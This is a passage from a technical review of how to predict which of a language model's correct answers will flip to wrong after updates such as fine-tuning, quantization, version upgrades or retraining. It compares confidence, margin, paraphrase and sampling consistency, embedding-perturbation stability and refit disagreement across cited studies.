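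*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how long hidden knowledge lasts. The researchers trained models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has, for example, six rules for writing it, and then fine-tuned them on sequences that use only three of the six. The dropped rules' share of the output soon fell from half to nearly zero. To test whether the models still understood these rules, the researchers replaced a rule in the input with a dropped one of the same meaning and compared the internal representations of the two inputs. These stayed almost the same for orders of magnitude more training steps than the models took to stop using the dropped rules.

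At a tenth of the learning rate, the models took about 10 times as many steps to drop the rules from their output, but about 100 times as many to lose the representations, as expected if a systematic push causes the first loss and accumulated noise causes the second. Steps in the same direction move the weights a distance proportional to the number of steps, while random steps move them a distance proportional to the square root of that number. When the researchers changed the training so that it stopped pushing against rules the model had already suppressed, the representations decayed just as before.

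Luo and colleagues got a similar result with a model that had learned English and French and was then trained on English alone. Its French output broke down before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that. Before they deteriorated, training on French again restored the language immediately. Afterward, the model relearned it much less readily. In two small code-writing models, the output failed before the representations deteriorated only in some cases.

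### Why many answers fail at once

A hidden fact is as useless as an erased one to someone who relies on the answer, but the difference matters for prediction because a shared shift can break many answers for a reason that can't be seen in any one of them. Palit and colleagues' model recalled groups A and B equally well before the update. The answers were split at random, so the two groups should also have had similar margins and consistency. After the update, recall of one group collapsed while recall of the other barely changed. Any signal computed from the old facts alone would have rated the two groups about equally risky, because the only relevant difference was which answers the update was going to favor.

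An item's margin still affects whether it survives a collapse. In this model, the shared shift used up nearly all of the margin of the facts that failed, and smaller changes specific to each fact used up the rest. Facts with unusually large margins were more likely to survive, but their margins couldn't predict the shift.

Shared shifts also make the number of flips hard to forecast. Suppose 1,000 answers each have a margin of 1.0, with s = 0.5 as before, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the update lowers every margin by 1.2. Each answer then has an 8.6% chance of flipping, so the expected number of flips is 86. But if the random parts are independent, the actual number will almost never be near 86, because it will be about 23 nine times out of ten and about 655 one time in ten. Testing a signal on a single update gives only one sample of the shared shift, however many questions the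 test includes.

The result also depends on when training stops. In a second version of the Palit model, which had the feed-forward layers that most language models use, recall of group A was 53% at step 30, rose to 93%, and then fell to 75%. Many facts that would count as flips at step 30 would not at the peak.

A shared failure is at least easy to notice once it has happened. The first model recalled only 12% of group A's facts, so ten random questions about that group would have produced about nine wrong answers. Ten questions about group B would have shown almost no sign of a problem.

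## Low confidence and small margins as warning signs

Confidence and margin are the easiest signals to collect, because engineers can measure them with one run of the old model before training the new one. According to the flip formula, they should work best when an update moves all answers by similar amounts and worst when it moves some answers much more than others. The evidence mostly fits this, but the type of task also matters.

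### Compression, the easiest case

Compression, the mildest common change to a finished model, rounds the weights to fewer bits to save memory. It adds no training examples that could push particular answers toward an alternative. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that compressed models tend to change an answer when the top two options were close before compression. Correct answers changed less often than wrong ones because their lead over the second option was larger on average.

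*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measures this movement in a small decision-making model by fitting a straight line to the margins:

margin after ≈ slope × margin before + offset

The slope stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, so rounding to a given bit width took roughly the same amount off every margin, from 0.02 at 8 bits to 1.23 at 3 bits. The scatter around the line also grew, so the line explained practically all the variation in the new margins at 8 bits but only 39% at 3 bits. Even so, a line fitted on half of the items predicted the share of changed answers in the other half to within 1.3 percentage points. For every kind of compression in the paper, the original margin alone ranked changed answers above unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.99.

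*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* shows where confidence starts to fail as a predictor of which answers will change. One of its two models was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions accounted for at least 98% of the answers that changed under 8-bit compression and 86% to 90% of those that changed under 4-bit compression. The 4-bit compression also changed a few answers that had looked safe, including 11 of the 18,125 on which one version's reference model had been at least 90% confident.

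These compression results count any changed answer, whether or not it was correct before. They show that confidence can be used to find unstable answers when the change to the model is small and has no particular direction, which is much easier than predicting which correct behaviors a new model version will break.

### Old-model confidence across version updates

Sheng and Lu provide the most direct test of that harder task. They studied five updates within families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2. They treated Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because the new model was much stronger. Each model answered each question once, with greedy decoding.

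On MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, the models chose an option without written reasoning. On GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH, they wrote out a solution. On HumanEval and MBPP, they wrote short programs, which the researchers ran against tests. Confidence was the probability of the chosen option or, for solutions and programs, the mean log-probability of the tokens.

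The table gives the range of AUROCs over the five main updates, counting only questions that the old model had answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Flips per update | AUROC of low old-model confidence | AUROC of low new-model confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 217–365 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.82–0.85 |
| GPQA | 38–61 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 |
| GSM8K | 31–132 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.62–0.78 |
| MATH | 115–248 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.57–0.68 |
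| HumanEval | 10–17 | 0.44–0.64 | 0.42–0.80 |
| MBPP | 17–40 | 0.48–0.70 | 0.62–0.79 |

Only the old model's confidence gives an early warning. It predicted failures fairly well on MMLU-Pro, but it was often little better than chance on mathematics and code.

The practical difference is larger than the AUROCs suggest, because flips were also much rarer on some benchmarks. Suppose an engineer checks the 10% of correct answers on which Qwen2.5 was least confident before Qwen3 replaces it. Assume also that the scores follow normal distributions, as in the earlier example. On MMLU-Pro, where the AUROC was 0.81 and 29% of correct answers flipped, the engineer would find about 97 flips in 125 checks, compared with about 37 if the answers were chosen at random. On GSM8K, where the AUROC was 0.68 and 2.6% flipped, the engineer would find about 8 in 120, compared with about 3 at random.

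The other two signals from the old model added little. On multiple-choice questions, the margin ranked flips about as well as confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 on MMLU-Pro. Attention entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the words of the question. If an attention head, one of the parallel units that compute attention, gives weight wⱼ to position j, its entropy is

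H = −log Σⱼ wⱼ²

Attention entropy is zero when all the attention weight is on one position and log n when it is spread evenly over n positions. Sheng and Lu averaged it over the heads in the last layer and got AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.65 on MMLU-Pro. Combining it with confidence or margin did not consistently improve the results.

The reversal described above for Llama 2 to Llama 3 on MMLU-Pro (AUROC 0.30) was milder on GPQA (0.44) and MBPP (0.41). This may be because a weak model's confidence partly reflects habits such as favoring a particular option letter, though Sheng and Lu don't test this explanation. If so, a stronger successor without that habit would fail on some of the questions that the weak model answered correctly and most confidently.

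### Why multiple choice looks easier

Sheng and Lu suggest that confidence does best on multiple-choice questions because of the form of the output. A multiple-choice answer depends on one decision, and confidence is the probability of that decision. A program can be fluent and highly probable throughout and still fail a test because of one line. They present this as a hypothesis, and at least two other explanations fit their results.

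One possible explanation is that confidence isn't the same quantity in the two cases, since averaging over a long solution can hide its one uncertain step. A measure based on the least certain tokens might do better. Rane's margin, which used the narrowest gaps in an answer, predicted flips from restarts well, though those restarts involved no update. Sheng and Lu asked the multiple-choice questions only without written reasoning. Asking the same questions both ways would help separate the effect of the task from that of the measure.

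The other explanation is lucky guessing, which is common on multiple-choice questions and almost impossible when the model must write a program. The old models answered only 28% to 33% of the GPQA questions correctly, and chance is 25%. By the formula that Harmon and colleagues use, about 100 of Qwen2.5's 147 correct answers on GPQA were lucky guesses. Finding those guesses helps clean up a test set, but it is weak evidence that confidence can identify a well-learned behavior that is about to fail. Guessing is less of a problem on MMLU-Pro because most of its questions have ten options. By the same formula, about 195 of Qwen2.5's 1,245 correct answers there were lucky guesses.

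The code results are inconclusive. With 10 to 17 flips per update on HumanEval, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of old-model confidence included 0.5 in all five updates. In two of them, low confidence predicted flips slightly worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.44 and 0.45. (An appendix table lists these as 0.56 and 0.55, apparently because it reports whichever direction scores above 0.5.) On MBPP, which has more programming problems, three of the five intervals were clearly above chance.

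Sheng and Lu also did not include a rerun control. They treat greedy decoding as fully repeatable, but Rane's restarts of a small Qwen3 model changed 1.4% of outcomes. Only 2.6% of correct GSM8K answers became wrong in the update to Qwen3, so noise of that size could account for a noticeable share of the flips.

### Answers that were already wrong

The AUROCs in the table depend on knowing which old answers were correct. Without that knowledge, the AUROC for the old model's confidence on MMLU-Pro falls from 0.74–0.84 to 0.53–0.59, below the 0.59–0.63 for the new model's confidence.

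Sheng and Lu's figures also show how the flips compare with answers that were already wrong. The AUROC on all questions is a weighted average of two AUROCs, one comparing flips with answers that stayed correct and one comparing them with answers that were wrong before the update. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, 880 answers stayed correct and 1,755 had been wrong. If A is the AUROC for flips against the earlier errors, then

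0.59 = (880 × 0.81 + 1,755 × A) / 2,635

which gives A ≈ 0.48. The same calculation for the other four updates gives 0.45 to 0.50. The old model was thus about as unsure of the answers that later broke as it was of the answers it already had wrong. Its confidence can separate fragile correct answers from sturdy ones, but not from existing errors. An alarm set on unlabeled questions would mostly find mistakes that users already face.

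The problem shrinks when the old model makes few mistakes. Qwen2.5 solved 91% of the GSM8K problems. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 on all the problems and 0.68 on the ones it had solved. An engineer with a list of behaviors known to work avoids the problem.

### Signals that need the new model

Once the new model exists, an engineer can use its confidence and also compare it directly with the old model. To test whether such comparisons improve on confidence alone, Sheng and Lu trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict flips from the new model's confidence. They then added one more signal and measured how much the AUROC rose on questions the classifier had not seen. The increase reflects only the predictive information that the signal adds to confidence.

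One of these signals, likelihood drift, uses both models to score the same text. For an answer written by the new model, it is

drift = mean log-probability under the new model − mean log-probability under the old model

If the means are −0.1 and −0.6, the drift is 0.5, so the answer is much more natural for the new model than for the old one. Token-level divergence is similar but compares the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step, instead of only the token the model wrote. Representation drift compares the models' internal vectors for the same text. It requires vectors of equal length, which only three of the five updates had.

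On MATH, likelihood drift raised the AUROC by 0.055 to 0.079 in three updates and made almost no difference in the other two. On MBPP, it raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.10 in four of the five updates. On HumanEval, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.11 to a gain of 0.22, but there were too few flips for this to mean much. Combining all the comparison signals rarely beat using the best one alone.

On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, the divergence between the two models' option probabilities predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00. This result is nearly circular, because once the old answer is known to be correct, any different answer must be wrong. An engineer could find every flip by checking whether the two models chose the same option.

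Using the new model's confidence, which requires waiting until after retraining, predicts flips only modestly better on these questions. It ranked MMLU-Pro flips better than the old model's confidence in four of the five updates, by at most 0.09. On GPQA, the old model's confidence ranked flips better in three of the five.

A large difference between the models doesn't reliably mean more forgetting overall, either. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares how far fine-tuned models had moved from their starting point with how much of their ability to follow instructions and solve math problems they had lost. More divergence went with more forgetting on one training dataset, but often with less on another. Each comparison had only six data points, so both patterns are tentative.

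### Sending risky requests back to the old model

A company that keeps the old model running could send it the requests on which the new model is most likely to have regressed. Sheng and Lu tried this in three cases, sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. They set the 10% in advance but chose the cases and signals after seeing how well each signal worked.

| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired using new-model confidence | Flips repaired using a comparison signal | Change in accuracy using the comparison signal |
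|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 40% | 27% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 15% | 31% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 0% | 29% | +1.8 points |

Only the Gemma case showed a clear net gain, of about three problems out of 164. The fallback repaired five of the 17 flips but lost about two answers that the new model had got right and the old model had not.

This balance makes fallback difficult whenever the new model is better overall. The Gemma update fixed about 47 HumanEval problems and broke 17, so returning to the old model on a random request was more likely to lose a correct answer than to recover one. To be useful, a signal must identify a group of requests on which the old model is correct more often than the new one. The comparison signals also require a lot of compute, because both models must process every request before the system can choose an answer.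 In the Gemma case, the old model had to write a full answer before the signal could be computed.

### Retraining from scratch

Low confidence is also associated with flips when developers retrain an image classifier on less data. In *PeriUn*, Yoo, Han and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers, removed 3,000 random training images, and trained new classifiers from scratch on the rest, as developers might when users ask for their data to be removed. The original classifiers had labeled nearly all of the 3,000 images correctly, so almost all of the new classifiers' mistakes on them were flips. About 8% of the images flipped on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and 35% to 40% flipped on a harder set with 200 categories.

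Outputs changed most on the images where the original model had been least confident, and these images accounted for most of the flips. Yoo and colleagues show this with curves and do not report an AUROC. Their update is also unusual because it removes from the training data the examples whose labels are being tested. The low-confidence images may have been ones the model had to memorize individually, while the remaining data was enough to get the high-confidence ones right.

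When developers retrain on a different sample of the same data, one model's uncertainty is less informative than a second model. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained classifiers that predict properties of molecules. On all nine of their datasets, disagreement with a single extra refit found more of the changed labels than the first model's own uncertainty did. (They count changes in any direction.)

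### Fine-tuning

Much of the evidence on fine-tuning concerns loss, the negative mean log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A low loss means the model is confident in that answer.

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) took a version of the open language model OLMo-2-7B that had already been trained to follow instructions and fine-tuned it on chemistry texts. They measured its loss on 50,000 of the instruction-training examples before and after this fine-tuning. The loss rose most on examples to which the base model, the version from before instruction training, had assigned the lowest likelihood.

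The base model's loss is therefore an early warning sign that adds information to current confidence. Feng and colleagues compared examples on which the instruction-tuned model had the same loss just before the chemistry training. Examples familiar to the base model were forgotten about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones. Two behaviors with equal confidence now can thus differ greatly in how well they survive retraining, depending on when the model learned them. However, the study measured increases in loss and did not count how many responses went from right to wrong.

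Experiments with much smaller models support the same conclusion about whole skills. Feng and colleagues mixed some music-related data into the general pretraining of some models but not others, then trained all of them on music until they stopped improving. The models ended up with nearly the same loss on music, so a confidence test at that point would hardly have told them apart. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen music data during pretraining had forgotten less about music.

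Loss early in training can also help predict which examples a model will forget. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers in two phases, training only the final layer for five passes through the data and then the whole network. An image's loss after the first phase of one run predicted how quickly a different run would forget it, with a rank correlation of 0.29 to 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The model kept training on these images, so the result applies to forgetting within a run and not to flips after a finished update.

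A small study of facts found no such relation. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the code numbers that a biological database assigns to its terms. Before training, they sampled 50 answers per term to see whether the model ever produced the right number. This predicted which new facts the model would learn fastest, but not which of the 43 facts it already knew would be lost. Facts repeated in the new training were less likely to be lost, so the content of the update mattered more than how well the old model knew them. With only 43 facts, the study could have missed a weak or moderate effect.

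### Training that protects margins

If small margins make answers fragile, training that keeps margins large should prevent flips. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, using image classifiers that must learn new categories. The old model was trained to recognize half of a dataset's categories, and the new one was trained to recognize all of them. Each added category is another possible wrong answer, so margins on the old categories tend to shrink.

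During training, Ricci and colleagues add a bonus k to the logit of every new category. Suppose cat is an old category and dog is a new one. For an image of a cat, the model has to raise the cat logit k further above the dog logit to reach the same loss. They remove the bonus after training, which leaves the cat with a wider margin. To limit the harm to the new categories, they also train the model to imitate both the old model and a second model trained normally on all categories, with extra weight on examples that those models classify correctly.

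On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, this reduced the flip rate from 14.0% to 9.3% across all test images from the old categories. On ImageNet, a larger set with 1,000 categories, the rate fell from 9.2% to about 6.0%. In separate tests on ImageNet, both parts of the method contributed. The bonus alone reduced the rate to 7.7%, and imitation alone reduced it to between 7.6% and 8.1%.

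Accuracy on the old categories improved partly at the expense of the new ones. In the version of the method with the best overall accuracy on ImageNet, error on the old categories fell from 28.4% to 24.7%. Overall error hardly changed, so error on the new categories must have risen, from about 37.4% to 40.8%. Making a model favor its old answers would prevent some flips even if the size of each image's original margin had no predictive value. The experiment therefore supports the idea that margins protect answers, but it doesn't test whether the old margins could have identified the images that flipped. Ricci and colleagues note that images the old model classified with high confidence can also flip.

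## Consistency across paraphrases, samples and refits

Confidence and margin come from one run on one version of the input. An engineer can also change something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the wording of the question, and check whether the answer changes. An update also disturbs the model, so answers that change under small disturbances may be the ones an update will break. Rewording can also reveal that a model is confident in an answer only for one exact wording, which confidence alone would not show.

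| Probe | What varies | Cost per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The wording of the question | One run per version, plus writing and checking the versions | Answers only |
| Sampling | The random choice of tokens | One run per sample, typically 5 to 50 | Answers only |
| Perturbing the input | The numbers that represent the input inside the model | One run per variation, about 30 | The model's internals |
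| Comparing refits | The training run | One run per refit, plus the training of each refit | Training data and code |

### Rewording the question

To test an answer's consistency across paraphrases, the engineer writes several versions of the question, checks that they all have the same correct answer, and gives each one to the old model at temperature zero. The consistency score is the share of versions for which the model gives its original answer. The check matters because careless rewording can make a question harder or change its meaning.

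If the model's probabilities are available, the engineer can also detect movement that doesn't change the answer. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compares the probabilities of the options under different wordings in three ways: by their correlation, by the correlation of their ranks, and by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where p and q are the probabilities under the two wordings. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If a rewording changes these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the answer stays the same and the divergence is 0.10. If another rewording changes them to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer changes and the divergence is 0.37.

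A model can look consistent on one of these measures and inconsistent on another. One Qwen model in the paper had correlations above 0.7 between wordings but a divergence above 0.5, so it ranked the options in much the same order while giving them quite different probabilities. For all the other models, the average correlations were below 0.2. Consistency was no higher for sentences from the models' training data than for new ones, so a consistent answer did not indicate that the model had seen the sentence in training.

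A brief literature search found no study that measures how consistent a model's correct answers are when questions are reworded and then checks which of those answers become wrong after an update. Jin and Ren come closest. They forecast which correct answers an update will break, but they use the content of the update rather than consistency under rewording.

### Sampling the same question repeatedly

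Sampling is easier to automate because nobody has to write new questions. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, ask a model the same question five times at a temperature of 0.7. They extract the final answer from each response, treating 26 and 26.00 as the same, and compute the entropy of the five answers:

H = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the share of responses that gave answer a. Five identical answers have an entropy of 0. A 4–1 split has an entropy of 0.50, a 3–2 split 0.67, and five different answers 1.61.

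Five samples give a coarse measure of consistency. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, all five samples will agree in 59% of tests, and the answer will look perfectly stable.

When a model answers a multiple-choice question without written reasoning, the option probabilities from one run show how often it would choose each option, so sampling isn't needed. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) computes consistency from these probabilities as 1 − H / log M, where H is their entropy and M is the number of options. Consistency on such questions is therefore mostly another form of confidence.

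Sampling could add more when the model writes out a solution, because repeated samples will disagree if one uncertain step changes the final answer. Sheng and Lu's confidence signal was weak on these tasks, but they did not test whether sampling would do better.

Most research on sampling is about detecting answers that are already wrong. In the tests by Arana and colleagues, entropy predicted whether the majority answer was wrong with an AUROC of 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.75 to 0.80 for three other models. Even for this purpose, agreement among samples can mislead. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On hard science questions, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller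 GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate.

Ding shuffled the options and found that part of this agreement came from a preference for certain option positions. GPT and Claude models, which come from different companies, also chose the same wrong option more often than chance would explain. Yax and colleagues found many medical questions on which a model consistently chose the same wrong option. They also trained models to predict their own accuracy. On unfamiliar topics, these predictions followed the models' consistency more closely than their accuracy, so the predictions were too high for these questions.

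Consistent errors matter less for predicting flips, because an engineer can start from a list of answers known to be correct. The signal is then useful only if it varies among those correct answers, and it may vary little. In the tests by Arana and colleagues, most correct answers had zero entropy, so any of these that later flipped would have had the same score as those that survived.

The older study by Ma, Yang and Kästner suggests how much this could matter. For 63.8% of its regressions, all 20 sampled answers agreed. If those samples came from the old model, these regressions had the lowest possible risk score and could at best tie with the answers that stayed correct. A tie counts as half in the AUROC, so even if every other regression ranked above every answer that stayed correct, the AUROC would be 0.362 + 0.638 / 2, or about 0.68. A test of this signal also needs a rerun control.

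### Facts graded by how reliably a model recalls them

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2, a Google language model, simple questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They varied the prompts and sampled answers, then fine-tuned the model.

Before fine-tuning, they put each question to the model in 10 prompts, each with a different random set of four solved examples. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer and 16 samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. The wording of the question never changed, so this tested consistency across examples and samples but not across rewordings.

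They sorted the facts into four grades and fine-tuned the model on facts from a single grade. The table shows the results of training on the unknown facts and testing on questions about other facts. The last two columns give test accuracy when the model did best on a separate set of questions, and after 50 passes through the training data, when it had learned all the new facts.

| Grade | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of facts | Accuracy at best point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
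|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All greedy answers correct | 24% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers correct | 23% | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| Weakly known | Only some samples correct | 17% | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | No answer correct | 36% | 0.6% | 3.2% |

The grades predicted which facts the model would answer correctly after fine-tuning, but not which would lose the most accuracy with further training. Between the best point in training and the end, accuracy fell by a relative 42% on highly known facts and 31% on maybe-known ones. If the model were more likely to lose facts it answered inconsistently, the drop should have been larger for maybe-known facts. But these are net changes, so some maybe-known facts may have gone from wrong to right and hidden part of the loss.

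The highly known facts allow a direct estimate of flips, because the model had answered all of them correctly in every prompt. About 44% had flipped after 50 passes on unknown facts, compared with only 1.6% after 50 passes on other highly known facts. The risk of flipping therefore varied widely within the same grade of consistency, depending on what the update taught.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained on mixtures of known and unknown facts and fitted a simple formula to test accuracy, in percent, throughout training:

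accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. The formula explained 86% of the variation. If half the training facts are unknown, the formula predicts that learning all the unknown ones lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points, which matches the fall the researchers saw with such a mixture, from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on seven kinds of question that the training data didn't include.

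The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of it. Replacing their answers with "I don't know" also helped. The model then answered only 56% to 59% of the test questions, but its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8% even after 50 passes.

This result came from one model, but Kaplan and colleagues later found similar damage in another. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes other work in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. Such a shift can replace an old answer, no matter how consistently the model gave it before.

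### Teaching facts in varied wording

If consistency across wordings protects a fact, teaching the fact in many wordings should make it last longer. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C.

The model learned the facts in one of two ways. One method repeated a single sentence in two formats. The other used 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, practical consequences, and contrasts with common beliefs. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of new questions about the earlier facts if it had learned all the facts by repetition, and 46% if it had learned them all from varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

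A further experiment casts doubt on this apparent evidence that varied wording protects a fact. The researchers taught each of 24 facts both ways, then followed each with ten more facts, also taught both ways.

| | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| **Original fact repeated** | 9.0% retained | 47.8% retained |
| **Original fact varied** | 7.8% retained | 44.2% retained |

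Varying the wording of the later facts raised retention of the original fact by about 38 percentage points, while how the model had learned the original fact made no clear difference. The varied wording therefore helped by making later updates less destructive rather than by making the original fact more durable.

The wording may not have caused even that, because O'Neill and colleagues did not control how far each update moved the weights. Training for 24 steps on one repeated sentence moved them further than 24 steps on varied examples, so the varied examples may have done less damage simply because their updates were smaller. After the model was taught 20 facts from varied examples, its score on 100 unrelated benchmark questions still fell from 81% to 62%.

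One result connects consistency across questions with later forgetting. After learning a fact by repetition, the model could often state it but not use it. For example, it might say that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C without concluding that a Zorvathine vessel would melt if it held liquid nitrogen. The researchers measured this gap after the first fact for 15 combinations of data, training method and type of weight update. Combinations with a larger gap tended to retain less after 20 facts, with a rank correlation of −0.68. However, the repeated sentences affected both the gap and the later updates. Because the correlation compares ways of training rather than individual facts, an engineer could use the gap to choose a training method but not to predict which facts are at risk.

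The model retained traces of many forgotten facts. When it missed every question about a fact taught by repetition, the fact's sentence still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability gained in training. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later.

### Perturbing the input: local stability

Rewording a question makes a few large changes to the input. A finer test adds small random changes to the input's embedding, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts text. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) developed this test in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* for language models that classify rows of a table, such as loan applications. They wanted to predict from one fine-tuned model which of its predictions would change if the fine-tuning were repeated with another random seed.

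They got the idea from fine-tuning a language model several times to classify points on a plane, changing only the seed, and coloring the plane by each model's predictions. Small patches of the wrong class appeared in areas where the model should have been confident, and their positions changed with the seed. If one model has such patches near a point, another refit may have one that covers the point.

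To compute local stability, the engineer first records the model's probability f(x) for its predicted class on input x. The engineer then adds random noise to the embedding k times to get k neighbors x₁ to xₖ, runs the model on each, and records the probability of the same class. The score is

S = (1/k) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − (1/k) Σᵢ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|

The first term is the average confidence among the neighbors, and the second is their average difference from the original input. Suppose two inputs both have a confidence of 0.9, and each has four neighbors:

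| Confidence of neighbors | Average | Average difference from 0.9 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.88, 0.92, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.90, 0.30, 0.85, 0.20 | 0.5625 | 0.3375 | 0.225 |

Stability can distinguish these inputs even though confidence can't. The formula applies a penalty of twice the shortfall when a neighbor has lower confidence than the original, and no penalty or bonus when it has higher confidence. Stability can therefore never exceed confidence.

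Hamman and colleagues also prove a guarantee. They assume that refits vary around a target function f̄, which is their average prediction. Within the neighborhood, each refit must differ from f̄ by at most α on average, and its slope must differ by at most t. The curvature of both functions must be at most L. If the neighborhood has radius σ, then

P(f̄(x) ≥ S − ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε² / 32)

for any ε greater than 2(α + tσ) plus a term of order Lσ². The argument is that a patch at one point can mislead, but an average over many neighbors is hard to move. If refits agree on average over the neighborhood, high confidence throughout it implies high confidence in the target function too.

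In practice the guarantee is too weak to certify a prediction. For the first input above, with a stability of 0.89, f̄ stays above 0.5 if ε is at most 0.39. With the 30 neighbors used in the experiments, the formula guarantees this with a probability of only 13%. Raising that to 95% would take about 630 neighbors. Developers also can't compute the smallest permitted ε, because α, t and L are unknown, as the paper acknowledges. And an individual refit may still give a different answer, because f̄ is the average of the refits.

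The evidence for the measure is therefore experimental. The researchers used six datasets, on income (Adult), loan risk (German Credit), diabetes, bank marketing, heart disease and the condition of cars. They turned each row into sentences, then fine-tuned T0, an open language model, on 64, 128 or 512 examples, 40 times per setting with different seeds. Depending on the setting, the 40 models did not all give the same prediction for 6% to 29% of test inputs.

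The table gives the absolute rank correlations of confidence and stability, each measured on one model, with the rate at which pairs of refits disagreed on an input. Confidence is listed first.

| Dataset | 64 examples | 128 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.66 / 0.90 | 0.62 / 0.96 | 0.69 / 0.86 |
| German Credit | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.23 / 0.89 |
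| Bank | 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.57 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.92 |
| Heart | 0.21 / 0.86 | 0.46 / 0.90 | 0.65 / 0.95 |
| Car | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.59 |

Stability did better than confidence in 14 of the 18 settings, often by a lot. It did clearly worse on the car data with 64 and 512 examples. With 512, confidence also did better on the paper's three other measures of disagreement. Stability did better in all 12 settings with a second model, FLAN-T5, though some of the German Credit and Bank figures in that test are identical, which may be a copying error.

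The confidence figures are open to some doubt. In a test on hospital records, the paper classes 22% of predictions as stable but not confident, with a stability of at least 0.75 and a confidence below 0.75. The formula rules this out if both numbers refer to the predicted class, but they may refer to different classes. If "confidence" was the probability of one fixed class, such as "will be readmitted", a firm prediction of the opposite would count as low confidence. The same choice in the main comparison would make confidence look worse than it is, and could help explain why its correlation on the car data ranges from 0.26 to 0.94.

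Measuring stability takes longer than measuring confidence but far less time than refitting. On the Adult test set, confidence took about half a minute, stability took 19 minutes, and training and running 100 refits took more than nine hours. The amount of noise has to suit the data, because too little makes the score equivalent to confidence and too much destroys the information in the input. The method also requires access to the embeddings, so it doesn't work on models available only through a company's interface.

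The study is limited as evidence about flips because it counts any disagreement between refits, including changes from wrong to right, and its updates change only the seed. Hamman and colleagues expect the guarantee to become uninformative after large changes in the training data.

### Comparing several refits

The most direct way to learn what another training run would do is to retrain the model several times with different seeds, keep the refits that are about as accurate as the original, and flag every input on which they disagree. Researchers call such disagreement among similarly accurate models predictive multiplicity.

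When the planned update is a refit, the share of existing refits that get a question wrong estimates the risk directly. If nine of ten answer correctly, the next one has roughly a 10% chance of getting it wrong. For any other update, refits show only the random part of the change in answers, because they were all trained on the old data. Refits that agree on ordinary test questions can also differ in how much they rely on shallow cues.

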